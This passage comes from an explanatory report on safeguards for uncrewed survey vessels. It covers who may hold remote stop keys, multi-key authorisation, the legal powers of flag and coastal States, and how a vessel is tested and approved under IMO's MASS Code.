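| Investigators can replay a decision | Run 100 recorded decisions ashore with the deposited model | Each gives the recorded result, within a stated rounding error |
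| No single party can block an investigation | Have the owner refuse to help, then the supplier | The other two key holders open the log each time |

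## Who should be able to stop a vessel, and can that power be abused?

The survey boat's log can show who stopped it, but only afterwards. Before the boat sails, its owner has to decide who will be authorized to stop it. Any of those people could also stop it for a bad reason or have their key stolen.

### Six possible holders

| Holder | What they could prevent | How they could abuse the power | What the law allows |
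|---|---|---|---|
| Master | A collision that the software and the operator have both missed | They gain little by it, but someone could coerce them | The master has the final say on safety |
| Owner | Further harm after a theft or a mistake at the centre | Overruling the master to save money | The owner runs the vessel, but may not override the master on safety |
| Manufacturer | Accidents from a fault in every boat of one design | Stopping boats over unpaid bills, or because its home government insists | Only what the contract gives it |
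| Satellite provider | A thief's use of its network | Cutting off a customer during a dispute | Only what its contract and radio licence give it |
| Flag State | Voyages by an unsafe vessel whose owner ignores warnings | Putting political pressure on an owner | It has the main authority over the ship, and on the high seas almost the only one |
| Coastal State | A vessel running into a bridge or spying in its waters | Trapping foreign vessels that are passing lawfully | It has limited powers near its coast, and fewer over State vessels |

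The master has the best claim to the power to stop a vessel. Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the MASS Code, every vessel should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation. But the master of an uncrewed vessel may work in the same centre as the operators, so the master's stop key should be on a device that does not use the centre's network.

A satellite provider can force a boat into a fallback state by cutting its service, even though the provider cannot sign an order. Anyone with a jammer can do the same, so the designer cannot take this power away from outsiders, but can make it less harmful.

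The flag State can also act without a radio key. The IMO wants the flag State, or an organisation it recognises, to certify each operations centre for each ship the centre operates. Withdrawing that certificate would stop a law-abiding owner, but too slowly to prevent a collision. The country where the centre is located may be able to act faster, because its police can enter and order the operators to stop. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* comes from a group that had centres outside the flag State on its agenda.

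### What the law of the sea allows

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives navigation rights to ships but does not define "ship". Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States all treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations. They do not think this is enough yet to establish a general rule.

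If the survey boat is a ship, only its flag State normally has authority over it on the high seas. Article 110 of the convention lets a foreign warship board it on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or a lack of nationality. Reynolds and Nasu (2025), in *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a warship may also do this electronically, by probing the boat's systems to find out whose it is. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the warship's State owes compensation for any damage. They accept that States could abuse the procedure, but say this does not make it unlawful. Their argument relies on an analogy with physical boarding, and other States may well reject it.

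Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Article 25 lets the coastal State take "the necessary steps" against passage that is not innocent, but lawyers disagree about how far those steps may go. According to Reynolds and Nasu, Churchill and Lowe read the article broadly enough to include arrest, while Gill would not let a State use it to enforce its navigation rules. On Gill's reading, a coastal State could not use false satellite signals to turn a foreign boat, even to prevent a collision. Reynolds and Nasu favour giving the State wide discretion, normally after it has tried to contact the operator.

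Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service have immunity. A coastal State may order a foreign warship to leave but may not arrest it. Reynolds and Nasu consider it debatable whether the State may turn an uncrewed warship away by jamming. US policy extends immunity to uncrewed craft on government service, so a US Navy boat and a commercial survey boat of the same design can have different legal protection.

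A legal power to stop a vessel does not include a right to hold its remote shutdown key. But States can set conditions for entry to their ports, and a State could require vessels to hand over that key before entering.

### One key for a whole fleet

Suppose an owner has 100 boats, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key. If one key stops the whole fleet, there is a 1% chance each year that the thief can stop all 100 boats at once. If each boat has its own key and the thefts are independent, the expected number of boats the thief can stop is still one a year, but the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. A port can cope with one stopped boat, but it may not have enough tugs for 100.

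Separate keys lose this advantage if the owner keeps them all on one server or if one key has authority over the rest. Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria examined both problems in *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper on electricity meters that suppliers can switch off remotely. In the paper's worst case, an attacker takes over the central control system, tells every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' keys so that nobody can restore power. Someone who stole a meter manufacturer's key could do similar damage by signing false certificates, which would compromise every supplier's keys at once. A boat manufacturer whose key certifies all its customers' consoles would create the same danger.

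Anderson considers a backup key, kept offline, that overrides a stolen key. This works against an outside thief, but perhaps not against an employee who has access to both keys.

### Buses and port cranes

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong had access to one bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, for updates and diagnostics. The other bus, a three-year-old Dutch model, could not receive updates over the network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop its bus or make it unusable, but does not report that anyone did so, even as a test.

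Other accounts make stronger claims. Fortune (2025) began its report by saying the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", and a commentary from RSIS (2026) says Ruter found a national security risk. Yutong denied that software could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). That denial does not rule out a remote shutdown, since a bus that loses power stops even if nobody can control its brakes remotely.

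Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* argues that the risk comes from remote updates, which a new Mercedes model also accepts, and not from the country of origin. This is right about what is technically possible, but the country still matters because it determines which government can pressure the manufacturer.

The evidence on port cranes is thinner. In 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that some Chinese-built cranes at US ports contained cellular modems that the ports had not requested. According to The Record, the committees called this a significant backdoor vulnerability but did not specify exactly what the modems were. An unrequested modem is a good reason to inspect a crane, but whether anyone could use it to stop the crane depends on what the modem is connected to.

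The most useful lesson from Norway for boat owners is that refusing the manufacturer a stop key isn't enough if they accept automatic updates, because new software can switch off the engine. Ruter's remedy suits boats too. Its buses have only one connection between their critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the buses, and it can delay updates to inspect them first.

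### Requiring two keys out of three

An owner can avoid relying on any single holder by dividing the power to stop a vessel among three parties, such as the owner, the flag State and the insurer. Suppose each party is reachable 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year.

| Rule | A genuine order gets through | Someone can misuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 95% | 1% |
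| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

Under the two-key rule, the chance that exactly two of the three holders are reachable is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 13.5%. Adding the 85.7% chance that all three are reachable gives 99.3%. The same calculation with 1% in place of 95% gives the 0.03% chance of misuse. Requiring any two holders instead of a single one makes the order more likely to get through and much less likely to be misused.

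These figures assume that the holders fail independently, but they may not. All three might keep their keys in the same model of security device, or one government might be able to coerce them all. If half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a shared cause, the chance of misuse rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%. A storm or network failure can also make all three unreachable together. If such events cause two of the five percentage points of each holder's unavailability, a genuine order gets through only 97.7% of the time. The holders should therefore use different equipment and networks and, where possible, be in different countries, although they would all still depend on the boat's own link.

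"Reachable" also has to mean reachable in time. The boat keeps moving while someone looks for a second holder.

### Delays, limits and local override

Anderson suggests that a meter should give its user notice, perhaps 14 days, before it switches to prepayment, so that an attack becomes obvious before it takes effect. A similar delay could apply to an order to disable a boat permanently, but not to an order to avoid a collision. In a 24-hour delay, however, a thief in a 20-knot boat could cover 480 nautical miles. The boat should therefore end its mission and hold position at once, then disable itself permanently only if nobody with authority cancels the order within the 24 hours.

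Limiting how many commands a key can send reduces the damage a thief could do with it. Under Britain's smart-meter rules, which Smart DCC publishes, each user sets a threshold for the number of messages it sends within a given period. For a fleet, someone other than the key holder should set the limit, or a dishonest employee with the key could raise it.

Each stop order should name one boat, and each holder might be limited to stopping two boats every ten minutes. Boats that are far apart cannot track how many stop orders the others have received, so the device that signs the orders has to enforce the limit and never release the key. In an emergency, such as a faulty update that made 24 boats dangerous, stopping them two at a time would take almost two hours, so a second holder should be able to lift the limit.

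Local override lets someone or something at the scene correct a bad remote order. Some prepayment electricity meters have a button that releases a small reserve until the customer can buy more. Anderson warns against going further and giving everyone an emergency "on" switch, because criminals would use it to avoid paying. Local override on a boat carries a similar risk, because the person at the scene may be a thief. After an order to end its mission, the boat's safety controller should still be able to use the engine to stay off a shoal, but a stranger on board should not be able to steer the boat away. If the boat has a crew, the master on board should be able to cancel a remote stop and record the reason.

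### Should stopping be easier than steering?

A stop can leave a boat in a ferry's path, though people often treat it as the safe choice and therefore as an order that needs less proof of authority. They have some reason to, since a thief who can only stop a boat can't steer it into a ferry, and a person who sees a swimmer ahead has no time to collect signatures. Britain's smart-meter rules judge an instruction by the harm it could do, rather than simply preferring "off". Smart DCC's *SEC Appendix AM* classes an instruction as critical if it could affect the energy supply, but excludes one expected to add to a customer's credit.

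With three key holders, accepting any one key instead of requiring two gets about 0.7% more genuine orders through but raises the yearly chance of misuse by 2.9 percentage points. If a boat needs one emergency stop a year, and a compromised key leads to one malicious stop, accepting a single key is better only if a missed stop does more than about four times as much harm as a malicious one. That threshold would be lower if the comparison included the time it takes to find a second holder.

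A single key is clearly enough to authorize ending a mission in open water, because a malicious order wastes a few hours, while a missed one could kill a kayaker. This holds as long as the boat chooses its own fallback and the sender cannot direct it anywhere. A single key is not enough for permanent disablement, because a malicious order could deprive the owner of the boat and a short delay rarely matters. Someone with a stolen key could still stop the boat each time it resumed its mission. After two unexplained stops in a day, the boat should require a second signature for further stop orders from that key.

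### Access for governments and manufacturers

The best argument for giving governments a key is that their other options are worse. A coastguard can hail a crewed boat, board it and arrest the skipper, but if an uncrewed boat does not respond, the coastguard may have to jam it, ram it or shoot at it. A signed stop order affects one boat, whereas Reynolds and Nasu warn that jamming across a wide band can disrupt other ships' radio and positioning and create a risk of collision.

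However, the owner of a vessel that trades worldwide would have to trust many governments. If 150 coastal States each held a key with a 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one key was compromised would be 78%. A government could also misuse its own key, for example to halt a survey that competes with one by a national company. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) points out that autonomous ships may gather information unintentionally, which could make their passage non-innocent. Uncrewed vessels need cameras and radar to navigate, so a government could cite this as a reason, or a pretext, to stop almost any of them.

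Giving the port State a temporary key is a reasonable compromise for busy ports. The boat would accept the key only during the visit, only inside that State's territorial sea, and only to end the mission. It would report each use to its master and its flag State. Elsewhere, the coastguard should call the contact listed in the boat's beacon. Navies are unlikely to give foreign governments any key, so neither arrangement would cover their vessels.

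Manufacturers should not be able to stop boats remotely, because a single company could then stop every boat it has sold. A manufacturer may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, but it can warn every owner within minutes without a shutdown switch. Anderson notes that meter manufacturers have to build a key into each meter for software updates anyway, and the same is true of boats. The manufacturer should sign its updates, and the boat should install them only after the owner has signed too. Some owners will ignore an urgent update, and the flag State can then withdraw their certificates, although this is slower than a shutdown by the manufacturer.

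For the survey boat, the powers could be divided like this.

| Order | Who may send it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| End the mission | The operator, the master or the owner's duty officer, alone | Two boats every ten minutes without a second signature |
| Stop propulsion | The operator or the master, alone | One boat per order, and the anchor remains available |
| Cut off a centre | Any two of the owner's security officer, the flag State and the insurer | The order does not pass through that centre |
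| Take over from a failed centre | The new centre, with one of the same three | The new centre must already be on the boat's approved list |
| Disable for good | Any two of the same three | The boat first holds position for 24 hours, and the master can object |

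## How would a complete vessel be tested and approved?

The owner can test each safeguard on the survey boat separately, but somebody still has to decide whether the whole boat is safe enough to use. Chapter 6 of IMO's MASS Code divides that decision into five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company seeking approval works through these steps with the flag State's maritime administration, and the steps may overlap.

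The survey boat is too small for the code, which generally applies only to vessels of 500 gross tonnage or more, but its owner can still follow the same steps.

### The design on paper

The owner begins with a concept of operations, which describes what the boat does, where and in what conditions, and who or what performs each task. For the survey boat, this might be inspecting pipelines in one bay, at up to 12 knots and in waves up to 1.5 metres, with one operator ashore supervising up to four boats. Every later step relies on this document. If the owner leaves out night work, nobody will test the boat at night, so the certificate should not allow night work.

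Before the administration approves the preliminary design, the owner adds a risk assessment and a summary of which tasks people perform and which the software performs, including in emergencies. A gap analysis lists every rule the boat departs from, such as one that assumes a lookout is on board. The owner also submits a plan for verification and validation. Verification checks whether the boat meets its technical requirements, and validation checks whether it is safe and effective in real operation. For example, a boat that always stops before reaching its programmed boundary would pass verification but fail validation if the boundary was drawn in the wrong place.

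IMO wants the test plan to cover faults, fallback states, security features and unexpected inputs, including those that arrive in the wrong order or at the wrong time. The tests should not create new hazards. During one test, the VICAR 602, with its anti-collision system off, hit a rowing scull.

The boat should be as safe as a conventional ship, but that standard is hard to apply. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, notes that IMO's rules do not clearly define acceptable levels of safety. He also finds little empirical evidence that autonomy makes shipping safer, apart from the benefit of having no crew on board to be hurt. The owner and the administration therefore have to agree on their own numerical criteria. They should do this before testing starts, or they may be tempted to choose criteria that the results already meet.

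### Looking for dangerous orders

The code refers designers to several methods of risk analysis. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses to prevent, such as an injured swimmer or a damaged ferry. They then draw the control structure, showing who sends orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, they ask when it could cause one of the losses. For an order to stop propulsion, the answers might look like this.

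| How the order goes wrong | When that is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends it | A swimmer is close to the propeller |
| Somebody sends it | The boat is just upwind of a shoal and cannot anchor |
| It comes too late | The operator's picture is several seconds old |
| It ends too soon | The engine restarts while the swimmer is still there |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. An operator might stop the engine upwind of the shoal because the display shows shallow water but not the pipeline that prevents anchoring. Nothing has broken, so a search for faulty parts would miss this hazard. The remedy is to show, beside the stop button, whether the boat can anchor.

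STPA is only as complete as the diagram. If the analysts leave out the channel for software updates, they will probably not consider a bad update. The method also does not estimate how often an accident will happen.

EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, hired the classification society DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method meant to help EU governments assess preliminary designs for autonomous ships. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out 19 steps. Analysts combine eight prompts, such as "not provided" and "too much/too little", with six types of cause, from hardware failure to deliberate action. That gives 48 combinations for each function, although many are equivalent. In one example, a vessel fails to slow down in harbour and hits the dock. The analysts rate the severity of the worst outcome,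 given a speed limit of 5 knots.

RBAT is strictest about whether protections are independent. An alarm from the controller that failed does not count as a separate protection, because the controller may fail without raising one. If the survey boat's operator can anchor, cut the engine or call a tug, but would learn of the danger only from one camera, the owner can count only one of these protections. RBAT also often gives less credit for an operator who waits for alarms than for one who watches continuously, which matters if the operator oversees four boats.

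*RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists as a strength that the method needs no estimates of how often parts fail. This is useful for new software, because nobody has such figures for it. However, the analysts use their judgement to decide whether a protection qualifies, so the owner has to test the protections the assessment relies on most.

### The operations centre

A remote operation centre needs a certificate for each vessel it operates, so a centre that controls ten vessels could face ten similar analyses. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, propose a shared database of hazards, causes and remedies to reduce the repetition. They modelled information flow in a generic centre and sorted the sources of hazards into four groups: data links, displays and controls, operators' mistakes, and design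 limits such as text too small to read. They then used expert judgement to rate whether 15 analysis methods could cover each group.

STPA was one of four methods that could cover all the groups, in some cases with extensions. RBAT was not credited with covering operators' mistakes. That seems harsh, since RBAT includes operator failure among its causes, but the paper's suggestion to combine it with a method designed for human error is sensible. The ratings do not measure how well any method works, and the team has not yet analysed a real centre. Reuse is also risky because a display that is clear with one boat may be confusing with four. Similarly, IMO says that if a centre approved for one vessel takes on a second, the administration may need to review the assumptions behind the approval.

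The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose a vessel's hazardous deviations in time to act. This is difficult because autonomous vessels are designed to leave their planned route when they detect a hazard. An operator who sees the survey boat turn off its line has to work out whether it is avoiding a kayak or has a fault. The owner could test operators by showing them 40 recorded turns, half of them justified, while they supervise three other boats, and counting how many turns they judge correctly while there is still time to intervene.

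### From the simulator to the sea

No single kind of test covers the whole boat.

| Method | What testers do | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the boat's software in a computer model of the boat and sea | Bad decisions in thousands of traffic situations | Anything the model leaves out, such as glare on a wet lens |
| Real controllers, simulated sea | Connect the boat's own computers to a machine that imitates its sensors, rudder and engine | Late messages, overloaded processors and mismatched data formats | A sticking rudder or a corroded plug |
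| Fault injection | Cut, delay or corrupt signals on purpose | Hidden reliance on a shared part, and alarms that never sound | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Authorised penetration testing | Try to take control of the boat, within written limits | Small weaknesses that together give access to the engine | Weaknesses that take more time or inside knowledge to find |
| Sea trials | Run the finished boat with its real operators | Effects of real waves, light, radio and people | Rare events, and conditions too dangerous to try |

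When testers connect real controllers to a simulated sea, a computer might calculate the boat's position 50 times a second and send the controllers matching satellite, radar and speed signals. The computer then uses the controllers' rudder and engine orders to calculate the next position. The controllers run as they would afloat, and testers can simulate running aground repeatedly without damaging a real boat.

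This is also the best place to inject faults, because the number of combinations grows quickly. If 40 parts can fail, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. At three minutes a test, testing every pair takes 39 hours and every group of three almost three weeks, without varying the order of the faults. Testers should therefore start with parts that share a power supply, a sensor or a software supplier.

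Penetration testers should also start on a spare set of controllers ashore, using keys that no working boat accepts. The owner and the testers need to agree in advance on what the testers may touch and who can halt the work. A report with no findings shows only that those testers did not get in during the time they had.

Before full-scale trials, IMO allows the administration to issue provisional certificates for the boat and its centre if the individual systems have been tested and the administration has accepted any simulation results. The certificates limit the trials to a stated period and area. IMO also wants extra protection during the trials, which for the survey boat could mean carrying a crew who can take over.

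DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes how project partners tested a system that warns navigators of uncharted obstacles, both in bridge simulators and aboard the ferry Bastø VI on the Oslo fjord. The system advised the navigators rather than replacing them, so they could still keep their own lookout if it missed something.

### Why five passed tests are not enough

The five safeguards can interact in ten pairs, and testing each safeguard separately may not exercise any of those interactions. Suppose the survey boat's command authentication passes its tests on the main satellite link, and its backup link passes with a short test message. The owner then switches to post-quantum signatures of 4,627 bytes, each of which takes more than 15 seconds to send over the backup link at 2,400 bits per second. If stop orders expire after ten seconds, the boat will refuse every genuine stop order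 sent over that link.

Ordinary changes can also make safeguards conflict. For example, the master might approve a route to a refuge, and the centre might later add a keep-out zone across it. If the boat then loses contact, its fallback response sends it to the refuge, but its geofence blocks the route.

The following three tests check for such conflicts. They use the limits given earlier for the survey boat, and the other figures are illustrative. Lines of buoys in open water represent the boundary, the beach and the shoal, and the testers add an imaginary cable to the boat's chart. A safety boat stands by.

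| Test | What the testers do | What the boat should do | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order with false GNSS near a boundary | While the boat surveys at 6 knots, 120 metres inside the line, shift its GNSS position so that it steers outwards at 0.5 metres per second, and set GNSS time five minutes ahead. After 30 seconds, cut the main link. Fifteen seconds later, send an order to end the mission by the backup | Stop trusting GNSS for position and time, accept the order, and hold position using its Doppler log and radar | The boat raises an alarm within 20 seconds of the first shift and accepts the order within 30 seconds of sending. No part of the hull crosses the true line. The beacon marks the position as doubtful, and both recorders show the same sequence |
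| Failed centre during a near miss | Cut Centre A's power during a handover to Centre B, as a remotely controlled target boat crosses ahead and a "beach" lies to one side. Once B has control, release an old order from A to resume 12 knots | Slow down, avoid both the target and the beach, accept B only with the required outside signature, and refuse A's old order | The boat stays 50 metres from the target and outside the beach zone. It never obeys both centres. The beacon names B within ten seconds of the takeover, and B answers a radio call within 30 seconds |
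| Blackout above a cable | At night, with the boat in silent mode above the "cable" in ten metres of water, cut the main power. The wind blows towards a "shoal" 600 metres away | End the silence, show two red lights, drift clear of the cable, then anchor | The anchor stays up until the boat is 50 metres past the cable, and then holds the boat short of the shoal. The beacon reports each change within ten seconds, and the log continues for two hours |

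In the first test, the false time matters as much as the false position, because a boat that sets its clock by GNSS would treat the genuine stop order as five minutes old and reject it. The testers should then repeat the test with the backup link blocked as well, to check that the boat's lost-contact response also keeps it inside the line.

The testers should run all three tests many times on the bench, varying the wind, speed and timing, before trying them at sea. They should also write down the expected behaviour beforehand, since it is easy to justify whatever the boat did.

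### How much do 300 trials prove?

If a boat fails a test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is about 1%, because a boat with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

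| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Working days at eight one-hour trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 4 |
| 300 | 1% | 38 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 375 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,750 |

The geofence test has only 30 runs, so a boat that passes them all could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten. Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the boat needs the safeguard. If each boat tries to enter a fallback state 50 times a year and 1% of attempts fail, a fleet of 100 boats has 50 failures a year.

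A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The owner cannot repair the fault and delete the failed trial from the count, because the other trials tested the boat as it was before the repair. The count should start again for everything the repair could affect.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the testers do ten runs a day for 30 days, and the weather largely decides whether the boat passes, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. If only ten of the 300 runs are at night, the bound for night work is about 26%. The formula doesn't apply to penetration tests, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it every time.

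### Why simulated trials count for less

Simulation may make 30,000 trials affordable, but if none of them fails, the 0.01% upper bound applies only to the simulated boat. The owner also needs to know how often the real boat would fail in a situation where the simulated one passes. Suppose the testers repeat 300 randomly chosen simulated situations at sea and find no such case. The upper bound on these mismatches is then 1%, so the real boat's failure rate could still be about 1.01%. The 300 sea trials alone would have supported a bound of 1%.

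Simulation is still valuable, mainly because it finds failures that the owner can fix and shows which situations are worth trying at sea. It is also the only reasonable way to test some events, such as a child falling into the water ahead of the boat, though the evidence is then only as reliable as the simulator.

In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) show how to decide what a simulator must represent. Their ferry follows a fixed path and avoids collisions by changing speed. Using steps from STPA, they identified unsafe outcomes such as a missing command or a command for the wrong speed. They then wrote a "contract" for each part of the system, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other parts. The motion planner guarantees commands that keep the ferry safe, assuming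 a valid route, accurate enough data on the ferry and on obstacles, and thrusters that respond accurately.

The tests therefore have to cover the situations in which those assumptions hold, and measure the guarantee directly, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The simulator also has to represent the planner's surroundings well enough, including errors in the sensor data. The paper reports no simulation results and gives no figure for the "minimum (agreed) accuracy" in its contracts. It offers a good way to plan what evidence to collect, but does not yet show that the ferry is safe.

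### Software that learns, and software that changes

Trial statistics are less reliable for machine-learned parts because their failures tend to cluster in particular conditions. Camera software might recognise kayaks reliably in July but miss most of them in October, when the sun is low, so three hundred successful trials in July would be weak evidence that it works in October. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the trials across seasons, places and types of boat, but they may not know which differences affect the software.

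Each update makes the problem worse because the earlier trial results no longer apply to the software on board. A new model that recognises red kayaks better may be worse at recognising white ones. If the supplier sends a new model every month and the owner can run only 20 sea trials before the next one, the bound never falls below about 14%. Replaying recorded decisions will reveal some new mistakes, but only in situations that the boats have already met.

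The safety controller's trial results can remain valid if its software, sensors and working conditions stay the same. This is a strong reason to keep learned components out of the controller and to base the most important safety claims on it rather than on the camera software.

### Final approval and class notations

For final approval, the owner links each test result to the plan and explains why the boat is as safe as a conventional one. A surveyor then inspects and tests the boat and its connection to the centre. An assurance case is a good way to organise this material because it sets out each safety claim with the argument and evidence for it. For example, the claim that the boat will stay out of a bathing area depends on the geofence, the defences against false GNSS signals and the override. If there is no evidence from fog, the gap is visible and the administration can exclude operation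 in fog from the certificate.

Twomey proposes continuing this work throughout a vessel's life. He applied his method to navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in the operations centre and a loss of situational awareness. An assurance case can still be one-sided, because the company writing it wants approval. The administration should ask an independent reviewer to look for evidence against each claim.

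Classification societies offer a more standard route. They assign class notations, which are labels showing that a ship meets a particular set of the society's rules. DNV has offered notations for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) since January 2025. According to DNV, these cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. They distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and show whether control is on board, elsewhere or both. The survey boat's navigation would count as supervised autonomy with control off the ship.

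Vogler, Sames and colleagues at DNV explain that the classification society assesses critical components separately from the vessel's overall design, so that builders can reuse a component that has already qualified. However, a component that qualified on a sheltered ferry may not suit a survey boat in open water. They acknowledge that the industry still needs more detailed numerical measures of performance and more standardised tests. Until it has them, two vessels with the same notation may have passed different tests.

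Buyers should also check which stage a product has reached. In November 2025 the shipbuilder Austal received DNV's approval in principle for its AROS controller. DNV's Jarle Coll Blomhoff said the approval confirmed the controller's technical feasibility and was a milestone "towards full verification", according to Naval Today's *Austal receives DNV’s nod for safety control system* (2025).

### After an update

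Once the boat is in service, surveyors examine it every year and more thoroughly when its certificate comes up for renewal. IMO wants an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. If a change alters the concept of operations, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

The wording could be read differently when applied to small security fixes. Waiting weeks for a surveyor would leave a known weakness open, but an untested fix could disable the stop order. The owner and the administration can avoid that choice by agreeing in advance which checks each kind of change needs.

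| Change | Checks before the boat works again |
|---|---|
| New layout on the operator's screen | Operators repeat the 40 recorded turns and an emergency stop |
| Security fix to the radio equipment | Testers repeat the order and lost-contact tests, and the first combined test on the bench |
| New camera model | Testers replay recorded decisions, run new simulations and repeat sea trials with a lookout on board |
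| Any change to the safety controller | Testers repeat all the combined tests, and a surveyor attends |

The owner should install an update on one boat first and watch it for a week before updating the other three, unless attackers are already using the weakness the update fixes. The boat should keep the previous version so the owner can restore it if the update fails. Restoring it brings back the old weakness, so that step should require a second signature, and the boat should stay in quiet water until a corrected update arrives.

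## Which of these safeguards does the law require?

A flag State could demand all of those tests before certifying an uncrewed vessel, but few laws require it to. The table shows how four instruments treat each safeguard: SOLAS, IMO's MASS Code, the cyber security requirements of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), and the European Union's AI Act as it affects ship equipment. "Binding" means that a ship within the instrument's scope must have the safeguard, and "recommended" means that a voluntary text specifies it. "Implied" means that the text specifies something the safeguard would help to provide, but not the safeguard itself.

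| Safeguard | SOLAS | MASS Code | IACS UR E26 and E27 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated command | Absent | Recommended (17.2.10) | Binding (E26, 4.2.6) | Implied (Article 15) |
| Remote shutdown | Implied (II-1/31) | Implied (8.4, 12.4.3, 16.5) | Implied (E26, 4.4.4) | Implied (Article 14) |
| Geofence | Absent | Implied (8.3, 16.4.4) | Absent | Absent |
| Identification beacon | Binding (V/19) | Implied (16.2) | Absent | Absent |
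| Tamper-evident log | Implied (V/20) | Recommended (9.10, 18.2.2) | Implied (E27, 4.1) | Implied (Article 12) |

Only two of the four entries are binding, and neither covers a craft as small as the survey boat. SOLAS requires AIS on larger ships, and IACS requires an authenticated connection on new ships that its members class. None of the four requires a geofence.

The SOLAS entry for remote shutdown comes from an old rule about crewed ships. Regulation II-1/31 requires an emergency stop on the bridge, independent of the bridge's control system, if the crew can control the engine from there. An uncrewed ship has nobody on the bridge to use it, so the owner would have to offer the flag State an equivalent ashore.

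### Which ships the MASS Code covers

The MASS Code is voluntary for governments but can be mandatory for shipowners. The resolution that adopted it invites governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. A flag State can do so by writing the code into national law or making it a condition of a certificate, and the owner must then comply.

IMO limits the code to cargo ships within chapter I of SOLAS, which in practice means mechanically propelled ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. The code applies to these ships only where the flag State considers compliance with the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The technology must also replace or supplement work that the crew would otherwise do in controlling the ship, so better automation alone does not bring a ship under the code.

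| Craft outside the code | Reason |
|---|---|
| Survey boats and most other small craft | They are under 500 gross tonnage |
| Ferries and other passenger ships | The code covers only cargo ships |
| Fishing vessels and private yachts | Chapter I of SOLAS does not cover them |
| Ships on domestic voyages | Chapter I covers international voyages |
| High-speed cargo craft | The code excludes them |
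| Warships, and government ships on non-commercial service | The code excludes them |
| Underwater vehicles | The code is for surface ships |

These exclusions leave out most of the uncrewed craft now at sea. The code would not have covered the NOAA survey boat in the Lake Erie collision, because it was too small and because a government agency operated it. However, the resolution invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels "as far as practicable", so a flag State could apply it to that boat.

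IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032. At the Maritime Safety Committee's meeting in May 2026, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036 instead. They probably chose 2036 because SOLAS amendments normally enter into force every four years. Missing the 2030 deadline by a few months may therefore delay the mandatory version by four years. According to IMO's report of the session, the working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

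In the meantime, IMO wants an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to draft a framework for it, so the committee invited proposals for its next meeting, planned for 14 to 18 December 2026. That leaves about three and a half years to collect evidence and negotiate a binding text. There are also few large ships to learn from. Japan, for example, told the committee about trials with four vessels and two operations centres.

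### What a goal-based rule leaves to the flag State

IMO's committee describes Parts I and II of the code as prescriptive and Part III as goal-based. Each chapter of Part III begins with a goal and lists functional requirements that serve it. Many of these requirements have more specific "expected performances". In the navigation chapter, for instance, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that people can override the navigation system, and its expected performance describes how the override should work.

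Under the code's general rule, a ship meets a functional requirement if its design meets all the associated expected performances. But the chapter on connectivity, which contains the clause on authenticated sources, has no expected performances. Taken literally, the rule would let any design pass. Flag States are unlikely to read it that way, so each will have to decide what counts as authentication. One might require a signature on every order, while another might accept a password at the start of the watch.

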